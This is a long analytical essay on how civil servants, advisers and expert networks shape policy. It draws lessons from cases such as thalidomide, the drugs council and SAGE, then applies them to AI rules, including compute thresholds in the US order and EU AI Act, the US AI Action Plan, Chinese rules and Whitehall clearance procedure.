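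Much stronger evidence had no effect when its policy implications were unwelcome. The epidemiologist Richard Wilkinson presented senior officials with research linking inequality to a wide range of social problems. The two officials who led the discussion called it "compelling" and "convincing". The next day Stevens emailed his colleagues to ask which policies should follow, and nobody answered. At another meeting, someone told Stevens that the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of inequality, was not a policy tool they could use. Meanwhile, people at the most senior levels were asking for policies that would look tough on crime.

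Officials had career reasons to go along with this. Colleagues advised Stevens not to specialise, to be useful and to find senior supporters. One interviewee had seen evidence that a prominent policy was failing, and his boss jokingly invited him to suggest a review and see how far that took him in his career.

Stevens admits that his six months of observation do not represent the civil service and that officials may treat evidence differently in less politicised fields. He also started from a list of concepts drawn partly from critical theory, which may have made him quicker to see ideology. But his observations largely agree with Page and Jenkins's interviews, since in both studies officials anticipate what their superiors will accept. Page and Jenkins regard this mainly as a democratic safeguard, while Stevens shows how it can keep important facts from the people in charge.

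The most relevant finding for technical staff may be what happened to the caveats. A specialist who supplies a number can lose control of it as soon as generalists start to edit the document. Suppose a government AI team finds that a model can carry out a cyberattack when testers remove its safeguards and give it extra tools. By the time the finding reaches a minister, it may have been shortened to "the model can carry out cyberattacks", and the minister would be acting on the team's evidence without its judgement.

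### Trust and reputation

Ministers and senior officials often judge a paper by the person who wrote it. Hugh Heclo and Aaron Wildavsky studied this by interviewing ministers and officials about British public spending for *The Private Government of Public Money* (1974). The spending process was extremely secretive. Talbot (2012), in *The Public Government of Public Money*, recalls that decades later Gordon Brown, as chancellor, could still withhold details of the budget from the prime minister and the cabinet until the last minute.

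The Treasury wanted to hold spending down and the departments wanted to spend, but each needed the other. In *Village Life in Civil Service Society*, a chapter in the second edition of their book, Heclo and Wildavsky (1981) argue that the two sides cooperated as members of a common society. A Treasury official told them that "a small group of people who grew up together" ran the civil service. These officials constantly judged one another's reliability. A department's finance officer who hid a problem might win one negotiation, but the Treasury would then examine his figures more suspiciously for years.

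In theory, repeated contact like this makes honesty worthwhile, and it explains how officials with no right to decide could have great influence on their colleagues. But Heclo and Wildavsky kept their interviewees anonymous and did little systematic counting, so readers can't tell how often a good reputation changed a spending decision. The system could also exclude people. An AI researcher who joins government from a company may know far more about AI than a Treasury official does, but hasn't spent years working with the same colleagues.

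Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) argues that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drew its power over medicines from its reputation among doctors, companies, politicians and the public, as well as from statutes. The FDA needed to look competent and protective to all these audiences at once. The book is a history of the agency based on archives, interviews and statistical work.

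The Food and Drug Administration's best-known test came in September 1960, when Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, received an application to sell the sedative thalidomide. Under the law of the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey repeatedly found the safety data incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Doctors in Europe then linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. The Washington Post reported Kelsey's role that July, and in October Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

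Kelsey's refusal was an exercise of delegated authority, and it also influenced Congress informally. That influence was possible partly because Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill under discussion and FDA staff had been asking companies for evidence of effectiveness before the law clearly required it. Carpenter therefore sees the 1962 act partly as ratifying what officials were already doing. The agency's 1963 rules extended the staff's influence on how the industry thinks about proof by dividing human drug trials into three phases, a scheme that regulators elsewhere also adopted.

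Concern for its reputation can also distort an agency's decisions. The public sees the victims of a harmful drug that the FDA approved but rarely notices people who died waiting for a good one, so an agency protecting its reputation has a reason to approve drugs too slowly. AI testing units may have a similar reason to warn too often, since a missed danger would embarrass them more than a false alarm. Where governments or companies dislike warnings, the units could instead have a reason to hold back.

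### Agreement among experts

The studies so far are mostly about officials inside one government. Peter Haas, a political scientist, looked at networks of experts who worked across borders. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, Haas (1992) calls such a network an epistemic community if its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging knowledge, and a policy project. Uncertainty creates demand for these communities, because ministers who don't understand a problem may not even know what their country's interests are, and experts who explain the problem can help to define those interests.

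Haas developed the idea from the Mediterranean Action Plan, a joint effort by coastal states to reduce pollution. In his 1989 article *Do regimes matter?*, he argues that the plan empowered a group of experts, who then redirected their governments towards new objectives. The experts worked as a coalition across countries, and national policies became more alike. Algeria, for instance, at first saw pollution control as a threat to its development but later supported the plan. In Haas's explanation, governments cooperated most where the experts had established themselves in the national administration.

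Cause and effect could also run the other way. A government may appoint marine scientists because it has already decided to take pollution seriously. Haas and the other contributors to the 1992 issue tried to address this by following policymakers' beliefs over time and comparing countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. This is stronger evidence than a single success story, although countries with active experts probably differ in other ways too.

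A change in policy also does not guarantee a cleaner sea. Frantzi, in *International environmental regime effectiveness*, describes the plan's effectiveness as ambiguous and dependent on one's viewpoint. The successes do not show how often such networks fail. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most later research focused narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases.

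Haas himself expected political power to limit what experts could achieve. One contributor, John Ikenberry, studied British and American economists who helped plan the economic settlement after the Second World War. Haas concludes from that study that expert agreement was possible only in areas "removed from the political whirl". So agreement and low political attention may not be separate conditions. When a subject becomes a political fight, politicians look for experts who support them, and dissenting experts get a larger audience.

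### Two advisory bodies that met resistance

The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs has a stronger position than most British advisory bodies, because the home secretary must consult it before changing the legal class of a drug. In 2008 it advised the government to keep cannabis in class C, the lowest, but the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved the drug to class B. In early 2009 the council recommended moving ecstasy down from class A, and Smith refused.

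David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the council by then. In October 2009 a research centre published a lecture in which he criticised the cannabis decision and ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy. Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed him on 30 October, saying that Nutt could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Several council members resigned in protest.

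The council had recognised experts, a majority view and a legal right to be heard, but ministers still overruled it on these two drugs. They seem to have cared more about the message that a lower class would send than about the ranking of harms. Stevens was working in government that year, and he recorded a demand for tough policies, which fits this explanation. Yet in December 2009 the government followed the council's advice and banned several less familiar substances, including the solvent GBL. The low profile of these drugs may have helped, but the council had also advised tightening the law, so this case can't show whether the experts persuaded ministers or ministers wanted to look tough.

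During Covid-19, the UK government responded very differently to advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) at different times within a few months. SAGE meets only in a crisis, and its membership depends on the event. For the pandemic, the government's chief scientific adviser drew on specialists in virology, epidemiological modelling, behavioural science and other fields, according to the Institute for Government's *Government and academia*. On 16 March 2020, Imperial College modellers whose work was feeding into SAGE published an estimate that Britain could suffer about 250,000 deaths under its existing strategy. A week later, Prime Minister Boris Johnson ordered a lockdown. The modelling probably influenced the decision, but ministers were also watching hospitals fill up in Italy, and several other European countries had already locked down.

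On 21 September SAGE advised the government to consider several measures, including a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown. The next day Johnson announced a return to home working and a 10 pm closing time for pubs, but no lockdown. He ordered one for England at the end of October. The committee and the disease were the same as in March, but the economic damage from the first lockdown was now visible, many of his own MPs opposed a second, and scientists were openly divided. On 20 September he had heard from several outside experts, including the Oxford academics Sunetra Gupta and Carl Heneghan, who opposed broad restrictions. The crisis seems to have strengthened the advisers most while the danger was new and Johnson had no respected expert to cite against them.

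### How AI compares

Across these fields, staff and advisers tended to have more influence when politicians paid little attention, when few other people had the expertise, when experts agreed and when a crisis created a demand for action. These patterns come from a handful of cases that researchers chose for other reasons. The conditions also interact, since a crisis draws attention, which brings out disagreement.

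AI has received a lot of political attention since 2023, when Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. By this measure, staff should have less influence over the main decisions than Page's officials had over decrees. But the attention is uneven and probably seldom extends to the procedure for testing a model's safeguards. Low attention also creates problems for staff. Some of Page's interviewees complained that they couldn't get their ministers to engage with an issue at all, and a rule that no minister cares about may never make it into a bill.

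AI expertise is scarce, and a few companies have much of it. Medicine is similar, because the manufacturer runs the trials and knows the product best. The FDA could refuse to let a company sell a drug until it produced the data, but the British and American AI units depend on voluntary access. Ministers can also call the companies directly, as Burnham did in November. Inside government, the scarcity probably helps technical staff. A generalist who changes jobs after a year and a half will see several generations of AI models, so improvised expertise goes out of date quickly. Technical staff therefore have subject knowledge that Page and Jenkins's officials mostly lacked, but they may not have those officials' skill at getting a paper through other departments.

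Haas's theory requires more agreement among experts than exists on AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that underlies modern AI. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, while LeCun has dismissed such fears as greatly exaggerated. A minister can find a distinguished scientist to support nearly any position, much as Johnson could in September 2020. Experts agree more on narrower questions that a test can settle, such as whether a given model can break into a particular simulated network. The staff of AI safety institutes may form a small epistemic community around such tests.

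Nuclear arms control is a more hopeful comparison for experts who warn of events that have never happened. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that a community of American experts played a key role in making arms control an accepted international practice. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders' expectations depended on the experts' theories and abstract models. A loss of control over AI has never happened either. But leaders already knew what a nuclear weapon could do to a city, while AI experts still have to persuade politicians that the danger is real.

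A crisis can help with that if its cause is clear. In the thalidomide case, the public could see the harm, knew which product had caused it, and learned that a named official had held the product back. Congress acted within three months of the newspaper report. The cyberattack on Britain's benefits department in November 2026 also created urgency, but the remedy is less clear. Ministers could respond with rules for AI developers, better security for government computers, or both, and different officials will have drafts ready for each.

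Fast change increases the need for advice but makes it harder to build the reputation that gets advice accepted. The FDA that Carpenter studied had decades to build its reputation, while the British and American AI units have already changed their names and priorities. The Institute for Government warns that when advisory groups are constantly reorganised, they find it harder to recruit and keep members, and their advice is used less. Specialist units probably face a similar problem.

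High-profile decisions about AI regulation now look most like pandemic decisions in autumn 2020, partly because strict rules could impose visible costs on business. Decisions about definitions, test procedures and reporting forms look more like the decrees Page studied.

### Studies of the people who work on AI

This comparison relies on other fields because there is little direct research on AI officials. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, report on a British workshop that included some of these officials. The 13 participants were five senior university researchers, four policy practitioners from regulators, and four people from think tanks, civil society and the private sector. They discussed AI systems that build long relationships with users, how to study these systems, and the obstacles to getting evidence to policymakers. One researcher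 coded the notes for themes and two others checked the results.

The workshop produced recommendations, including earlier contact with policymakers and rules that focus on the effects on users. It did not examine how the four practitioners affected any decision. Its most useful result on influence may be the incidental finding that participants seldom disagreed. Pi and colleagues suggest that one reason is that most of them worked on AI safety or on critical theory about AI, while few were building AI tools. A minister who consulted this group would have heard something close to a consensus, partly because of who had been invited.

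Fuller studies would take time. Page's book on decrees appeared in 2012, four to seven years after governments made them. With a similar delay, the first detailed accounts of AI rules from 2023 would appear in about 2027 or later. Researchers would also face more secrecy than Page did, because test results for unreleased models can involve both national security and trade secrets. Stevens got access by taking a temporary job in the team he studied. An AI researcher could do the same through a government placement, but would probably need clearance to join the team and permission to publish the findings.

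## How officials write technical choices into AI rules

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told companies to report to the US government when they trained an AI model with more than 10^26 operations. Less than six weeks later, EU negotiators agreed on an AI Act with extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A model between the two thresholds would be presumed to pose a "systemic risk" under the EU act but would not have to be reported under the US order. The two requirements never applied at the same time, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and the European duties began to apply that August.

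Both figures are compute thresholds. Whoever writes one has to choose what to measure, what counts towards the total and how high to set the threshold, and each choice changes which companies must comply.

### Counting a model's operations

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and developers train it on text that they divide into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Engineers usually estimate the total like this:

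training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024, has about 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is more than three times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. With the same number of parameters, Meta would have had to use fewer than about 4.1 trillion tokens to stay below the EU threshold, and about 41 trillion to cross the American one.

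Drafters like compute as a measure because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. In KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), an Associated Press report, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, said that by general consensus it was "sort of the best thing we have". Google (2023) told EU negotiators that compute was unsuitable because it does not reflect what a model does, and recommended performance tests instead. Tests measure something closer to danger, but they come later, and somebody still has to choose the tests and the pass mark.

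The formula covers only the main training run. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that Biden's order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. A company whose main run fell just below the American threshold could therefore have argued that it had nothing to report. Fine-tuning probably does count under the AI Act, because an explanatory passage includes it, along with the generation of artificial training data. A company that used 9 × 10^24 operations on its main run and another 2 × 10^24 on fine-tuning would therefore cross the European threshold.

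Outsiders easily get these details wrong. The Associated Press described the threshold in the American order as 10^26 operations per second, but the order counted total operations over the whole of training. Hub France IA (2023), a French AI association, made the same mistake about an early EU plan. The order's per-second threshold was for computing clusters, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives it as 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. If reporters and an industry group confuse a speed with a total, a minister with ten minutes to read an official's paper probably won't notice a mistake in it. Regulators also have trouble checking compute totals because they rely on developers' own figures.

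### Where the two figures came from

Biden's order applied the 10^26 threshold only until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. The order also had a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, warned that companies crossing either the American or the European threshold would spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which was likely to be one of those companies.

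The main American figure was higher than any model then on the market was thought to have used. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), which calls the figure arbitrary, collects outside estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's slightly later Gemini 1.5. The order would therefore first apply to the next generation of models. Scott Wiener, a California state senator who put the same figure in a bill, defended leaving out existing models because they had already been tested for highly hazardous capabilities. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere's nonprofit arm, found "no clear scientific support" for using such figures as a proxy for risk. They could both be right, since the figure was a sensible guess at where untested models began but no experiment had shown that danger began there.

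Some of the drafting took place outside government. Politico reported in December 2023 that staff of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, played a key role in the order, including its reporting requirements for the most powerful models. Politico's sources were a recording of an internal RAND meeting and a researcher who knew about the drafting. This is good evidence that RAND influenced the reporting requirements, but it doesn't establish that RAND picked the number.

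The origin of the European figure is better documented. In October 2023 Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council, where the EU's national governments negotiate laws. Spanish officials circulated a plan with a special tier for "very capable foundation models", which they proposed to define by computing power. RCG, a research group concerned with global catastrophes, suggested an initial threshold of 10^24, which only seven models then exceeded. In early November the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the bill, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, responded to the Council with four criteria of their own, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*.

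The Spanish presidency's draft of 28 November, published by the Council of the European Union (2023), set the training compute threshold at 10^26, the same as Biden's. By the time the negotiators reached their political agreement on 8 December, the figure was 10^25. No model known at the time would have met the original threshold, but according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the lower one covered one model whose developer had officially reported crossing it, Inflection-2, and a few others by estimate, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

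Almost everyone who commented on the change criticized it. KI Bundesverband (2023), the German AI industry association, complained that the negotiators had tightened a criterion it already opposed. Hacker (2023), a legal scholar, thought the threshold was still too high. He expected it to cover perhaps three or four models and argued that even models trained with 10^24 FLOP carried safety and cybersecurity risks.

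The November draft and the final article show that the figure fell tenfold in ten days, but neither identifies who asked for the lower one. According to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, Commission officials told journalists after the deal that 10^25 was an initial threshold meant to capture the most advanced models of the time, and that the Commission could later update it and combine it with other benchmarks. This explains the choice of 10^25 but not the earlier choice of 10^26. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* says that Epoch, a research institute that keeps a widely used database of models and their training compute, helped the Commission's Joint Research Centre that year through consultations and collaborations. Epoch doesn't claim to have set any threshold, so this is evidence only that it had access to the Centre.

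### How well the figures have aged

According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had crossed the European threshold of 10^25 training operations, and two had crossed the American threshold of 10^26. The paper's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the European threshold, with a 90% range of 103 to 306, and 81 above the American one. Officials chose the European threshold to cover frontier models, but it now also covers many models well behind the frontier.

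Algorithms have improved too, which creates the opposite problem. Epoch found in 2023 that several techniques could improve a trained model by as much as 10 to 100 times more training compute would, usually for less than a tenth of the cost of the original training. A developer could train a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, add one of these techniques, and match a model trained with 5 × 10^25 while staying under the European line. CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, warned in 2025 that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Raising the line would exempt weaker models from the extra duties, but also efficient ones that may be dangerous.

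The Commission can change the threshold. It listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. One recommendation, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is to raise the threshold to 10^26, the figure the Spanish presidency used in November 2023.

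Officials have meanwhile added compute thresholds of their own. The AI Act has duties for all general-purpose models but defines them without a number. An explanatory passage suggests counting models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data, but gives no compute figure. *The EU is asking for feedback on frontier AI regulation* explains that, in a 2025 consultation, the Commission proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and its training had used more than 10^22 operations. The final guidelines from the European Commission (2025) raised that figure to 10^23. Training a model with one billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 operations, so the model would exceed the draft threshold but not the final one, even though it has the billion parameters mentioned in the explanatory passage.

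The AI Office also had to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes legally responsible for the result. It set the threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original model. No parliament voted on that fraction, or on the figures of 10^22 and 10^23. For models with systemic risk, a third of 10^25 operations is about 3.3 × 10^24, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the AI Office assumed no existing modification was that large.

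Finn (2026), in *Beyond FLOPs*, places state regulators somewhere between the Trump administration, which has been removing barriers to AI, and the EU. California kept the compute threshold from Biden's order after the order itself was revoked. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to models above "10^26 integer or floating-point operations", the exact phrase in the order. The drafters also closed a gap in the order by specifying that fine-tuning counts toward the threshold. Courts could use compute too, since *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that they might treat a high amount as a sign that a developer should have foreseen harm.

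### The officials and assistants behind the AI Act

The compute threshold was a late fix to a law that Commission officials had designed for other kinds of AI. A team in the Commission's digital department, led by the lawyer Gabriele Mazzini, wrote the April 2021 proposal after an expert group had reported. They modelled it on EU product-safety law, in which duties depend on what a product is for. Software that sorts job applications, for example, is high-risk because the law lists hiring as a high-risk use.

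This design didn't clearly cover models without a fixed purpose. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that such models fell outside the proposal altogether and that a list of uses was too static for the AI of 2023. Under the original text, a company that used a large language model to build a hiring tool would have had heavy duties, while the company that built the model would have had almost none. The officials probably didn't intend to favour the big developers, since ChatGPT appeared 19 months after they finished the proposal.

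The Council and Parliament wrote different articles to fill the gap. According to the Spanish presidency's November note, a merged version had been prepared "at technical level". At that level, officials from the Council presidency and the Commission work through the text line by line with parliamentary assistants, and leave what they can't settle to the politicians. Dan Nechita, who ran Tudorache's office, and Laura Caroli, an assistant to Benifei, did much of this work for Parliament.

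Some of these assistants had their own public agendas. In *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness*, Zenner introduces himself as head of office to Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament, and as a campaigner for reform of Parliament. The assistants' titles and presence at the meetings show that they could affect the text, but connecting one of them to a particular clause would require the drafts from those meetings.

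Outsiders also drafted clauses. A week before the final deal, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre, published legal text that would require developers to report the computing power, hardware and time used in training. The final act also requires developers to document their training compute. But Parliament's earlier draft already included a requirement to describe computing power and training time, so the resemblance doesn't show that anyone borrowed from Stanford.

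Elected governments intervened on the larger question of whether to regulate the developers of these models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes this as one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied topics of the negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy demanded codes of conduct that would initially carry no sanctions, and their opposition put the whole law at risk, according to press reports summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct*. They got part of what they wanted, because the final act has binding duties and fines but lets developers show that they comply by following a code of practice.

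### Holding the pen in the White House

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 recommendations for federal agencies. Its main drafter, Dean Ball, described how he wrote it in an interview with Statecraft, *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, shortly after he left government. Ball was a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had 25 or 30 staff, controlled no budget and could not give agencies orders. But the office "held the pen", and Ball himself kept the draft for most of the process. When two agencies wanted incompatible changes, whoever had the draft chose between them.

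Ball also sent each agency only the recommendations that concerned it, each with its introductory paragraph and the neighbouring items in the same list. This divided the plan into 20 to 40 parallel negotiations. Other White House offices received the full text about a month in advance, while agencies saw it at the last minute and had to approve only their own parts. Ball wanted to avoid leaks, delay and comments from career staff on subjects outside their field. The method also made it hard for any agency to object to the plan as a whole.

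In the same interview, Ball complains that career officials used to send him memos with almost no context and give him two hours to respond. He gave the agencies much more time, but he too gained influence by limiting the information he shared.

Ball had little time to develop new ideas. He told The Ringer's *American democracy as we know it might not survive this technology* (2026) that he joined in April 2025, and that by late that month the draft was about 75% similar to the published plan. He had done most of the research before he arrived. The government's request for public input drew more than 10,000 comments, and Ball found some extremely useful, especially on power for data centres. Groups representing dairy farmers also commented. Ball wanted a section on agriculture but dropped it because he wasn't confident enough in any particular proposal, and the published plan gives no sign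 that he considered it.

Ball had to write within the aim the president had set, which was American dominance in AI. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), he rejects the idea that advisers may depart from the president's wishes because they know more about the subject. He also describes his own part differently on different occasions. He told The Ringer that he had played "a role" alongside many other people and had spent much of his time getting documents through the agencies' approval processes. Both descriptions may be accurate, but both come from Ball, who has reasons for both pride and modesty about the plan.

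The plan also gave Ball unusual freedom because it bound nobody. He calls it a "should" document with no "shalls". The accompanying executive orders could bind agencies, and they went through the normal consultation process. Ball had this freedom only while he was drafting. FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan* reports that he left in August 2025, saying that others were better suited to carrying out the plan. In 2026 he announced on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he was joining the company. By July a senior administration official was publicly attacking his views on regulation, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

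### Expert drafts in China

In China, scholars and state research institutes do some of the early work that officials and assistants did in Brussels. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) and a sequel, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, describes the process behind China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI as a funnel. A public problem attracts attention, party ideology limits the acceptable responses, and scholars, companies, journalists and policy institutes argue over the details. Officials, mainly at the Cyberspace Administration of China, then turn some of these ideas into rules.

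Even the vocabulary can come from outside the state. The 2022 rules on deepfakes use the term "deep synthesis", which Sheehan traces to the technology company Tencent. The term is a more neutral name for a technology with commercial uses, but it is also broader, so Tencent may have improved the technology's reputation without reducing its own duties.

The April 2023 draft of China's rules on generative AI made providers responsible for ensuring that their training data were true and accurate. Chinese scholars and companies criticised the draft, and the final text in July only required providers to take effective measures to improve the data. It also no longer covered systems that the public couldn't use. The criticism probably contributed to these changes, but the government was also worried about a weak economy and about falling behind the United States, and we can't tell from the two texts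 how much each of these mattered.

Scholars have had less success with a general AI law. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023, and a group of legal scholars followed with another in March 2024. The State Council, China's cabinet, had planned to submit a bill to the legislature, but its 2025 legislative plan no longer listed one.

Experts again seem to matter most in the details. In a 2024 document, China's cybersecurity standards committee, whose members include state institutes and companies, tells providers to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and requires at least 96% of them to be acceptable. Like the compute thresholds, these seemingly technical numbers also determine how much banned content the state will tolerate and how much checking a small company has to pay for.

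### Guidance that becomes law by reference

Officials can affect the law by writing guidance that legislators later put into statutes. In 2020 Congress told NIST, the US standards institute, to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, organising the work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. Several state legislatures have since written the framework into statutes.

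Colorado went furthest with its 2024 AI act, which required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company that found and fixed a violation could defend itself against the state attorney general by showing that it followed NIST's framework or a similar one. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it. They failed to agree on a revision in 2025 and postponed the act to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026).

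The act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement that starts on 1 January 2027, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado scales back AI law with targeted implications for health care* (2026). The replacement sets new requirements for technology that helps to make important decisions about people, according to the official summary in Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It drops mandatory impact assessments and company risk-management programmes, as well as the defence tied to NIST's framework, according to Baker McKenzie's *Colorado legislature approves comprehensive rewrite of state AI law* (2026).

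NIST's work has a smaller legal role elsewhere. A 2025 Montana law requires operators who let AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk-management policy that takes NIST's framework into account. A Texas law in force since January 2026 protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's supplement on generative AI or another recognised framework.

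The Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the supplement, so NIST can change what a Texas company needs to show without a vote in Texas. The Action Plan recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the main framework. A similar edit to the supplement would automatically apply in Texas, although companies there could still rely on a different framework.

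### Whether politicians had a real choice

Critics can fairly accuse officials of presenting political choices as technical ones. Setting a threshold means deciding how much trouble to cause companies in order to reduce a danger of unknown size, and expertise in AI gives nobody a special right to decide that. The Spanish presidency's note of 28 November 2023 shows how such a choice can escape attention. In it, the presidency asked national ambassadors whether they could accept the rules on general-purpose models, and then raised two particular points, on energy reporting and open-source models. The covering text mentioned a threshold for computing power, but the figure, 10^26, was in an annex, on the eighth page.

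Elected politicians could change these texts and often did. Three governments nearly stopped the AI Act, Trump revoked Biden's order, and Colorado's legislators repealed their own law before it took effect. In these cases politicians rejected or reopened a whole policy, but there is little evidence that they examined the technical details. Trump removed the 10^26 threshold along with everything else in the order.

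Replacement texts also tend to reach legislators nearly finished. In Colorado, a working group that included lawmakers and staff from the offices of the governor and the attorney general released a proposal in March 2026, and the legislature adopted it "nearly verbatim", according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). When the European Parliament voted to amend the AI Act on 16 June 2026, it passed only one amendment, a compromise that reflected what the institutions had already agreed, according to the Council of the European Union (2026). Politicians took part in both negotiations, so the votes were more than a formality, but most of the legislators who voted faced something close to Romer and Rosenthal's single option.

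The fall from 10^26 to 10^25 is the best evidence for the reply, because somebody changed the number itself during the political negotiations. If a minister or a member of Parliament insisted on the lower number, politicians check details more closely than Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. If an assistant or a Commission official suggested it and the politicians agreed late at night, the case supports the model.

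The charge is stronger once a law has passed. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council may block but not rewrite. Neither can block the Commission's guidelines, where officials put the 10^23 presumption and the one-third rule.

Politicians can make the choice behind these numbers without understanding floating-point arithmetic. In November 2023, the ambassadors' note could have included the question of whether the extra duties should apply to models already on sale or only to the next generation.

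## Advisers and networks between departments

A definition or threshold that one team writes needs the agreement of other departments before it becomes government policy. Under collective responsibility, British ministers may argue about a policy in private but must all defend the result in public. Officials do most of the arguing for them, and only a few of those officials can judge the technical content of AI policy.

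### How a paper clears Whitehall

Suppose the business department wants a bill that makes developers submit frontier models to government tests before release. An official there first asks colleagues in other departments how they would react. The *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), the Cabinet Office's manual for officials, says this should happen as early as possible, before anyone seeks formal agreement. A specialist from the AI Security Institute can contribute most at this stage. She might point out that testing a model only with its safeguards on will miss what criminals could do with a stolen copy. The official can then add a second test by changing a sentence, without having to raise the omission with ministers.

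The business secretary then gets a submission. David Davis, Brexit secretary from 2016 to 2018, complains in the Institute for Government's *Making decisions in government* that a paper of five or ten pages arrived under a two-page summary, a one-page summary and a private secretary's handwritten note. He saw this as a way of controlling the debate. Each layer also gives somebody a chance to drop a caveat, as Stevens's colleagues dropped his.

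If the business secretary agrees, she needs consent from two committees of ministers. A Cabinet committee that covers the subject has to approve the policy, and the Parliamentary Business and Legislation Committee has to find a place for the bill in the government's programme. Committees often decide by letter, in a "write-round". The minister writes to the members, who have five working days to comment, or nine when Parliament is in recess. The chair needs another four days to confirm the result, so even an uncontested proposal can take nearly two weeks.

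Only a minister can block a proposal in a write-round. An expert who thinks a proposed test would be useless has to persuade her minister to raise an objection with the committee's chair. The Cabinet Secretariat, the officials who run the committees' business, then tries to broker a compromise or calls a meeting. A department with no AI specialists has little chance of finding one in five days, so its officials probably ask the same few people who helped write the proposal. If so, the department agrees to the proposal without getting an independent opinion.

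Departments settle many disputes before the letters go out. Officials complain that the write-round sometimes delays a decision by several weeks after departments have already settled the contentious points, according to PoliticsHome's *Whitehall Decision-Making Procedure Could Be Overhauled To Stop Delays*. John Healey, whom Burnham made chancellor in July 2026, recalls in the Institute for Government's *Cabinet committees* that as a junior minister he saw very few committees take decisions "that haven't essentially been prepared in advance". Steve Baker, a former Conservative minister, told PoliticsHome that write-rounds created an immense amount of pointless work, but that without them colleagues' plans would surprise ministers.

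Once both committees have agreed, the department normally sends instructions to the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, about 50 lawyers who draft all government bills. They look for gaps in a policy and ways people could avoid it, so they might well ask whether fine-tuning counts towards a compute threshold. But they tend not to specialise in particular areas of law and depend on the department for the answer. Officials who have worked on bills say they had to develop the policy in much more detail than for other purposes. That detail probably goes well beyond what ministers saw in the write-round, so the instructions are a good place for a specialist to reword a policy unnoticed.

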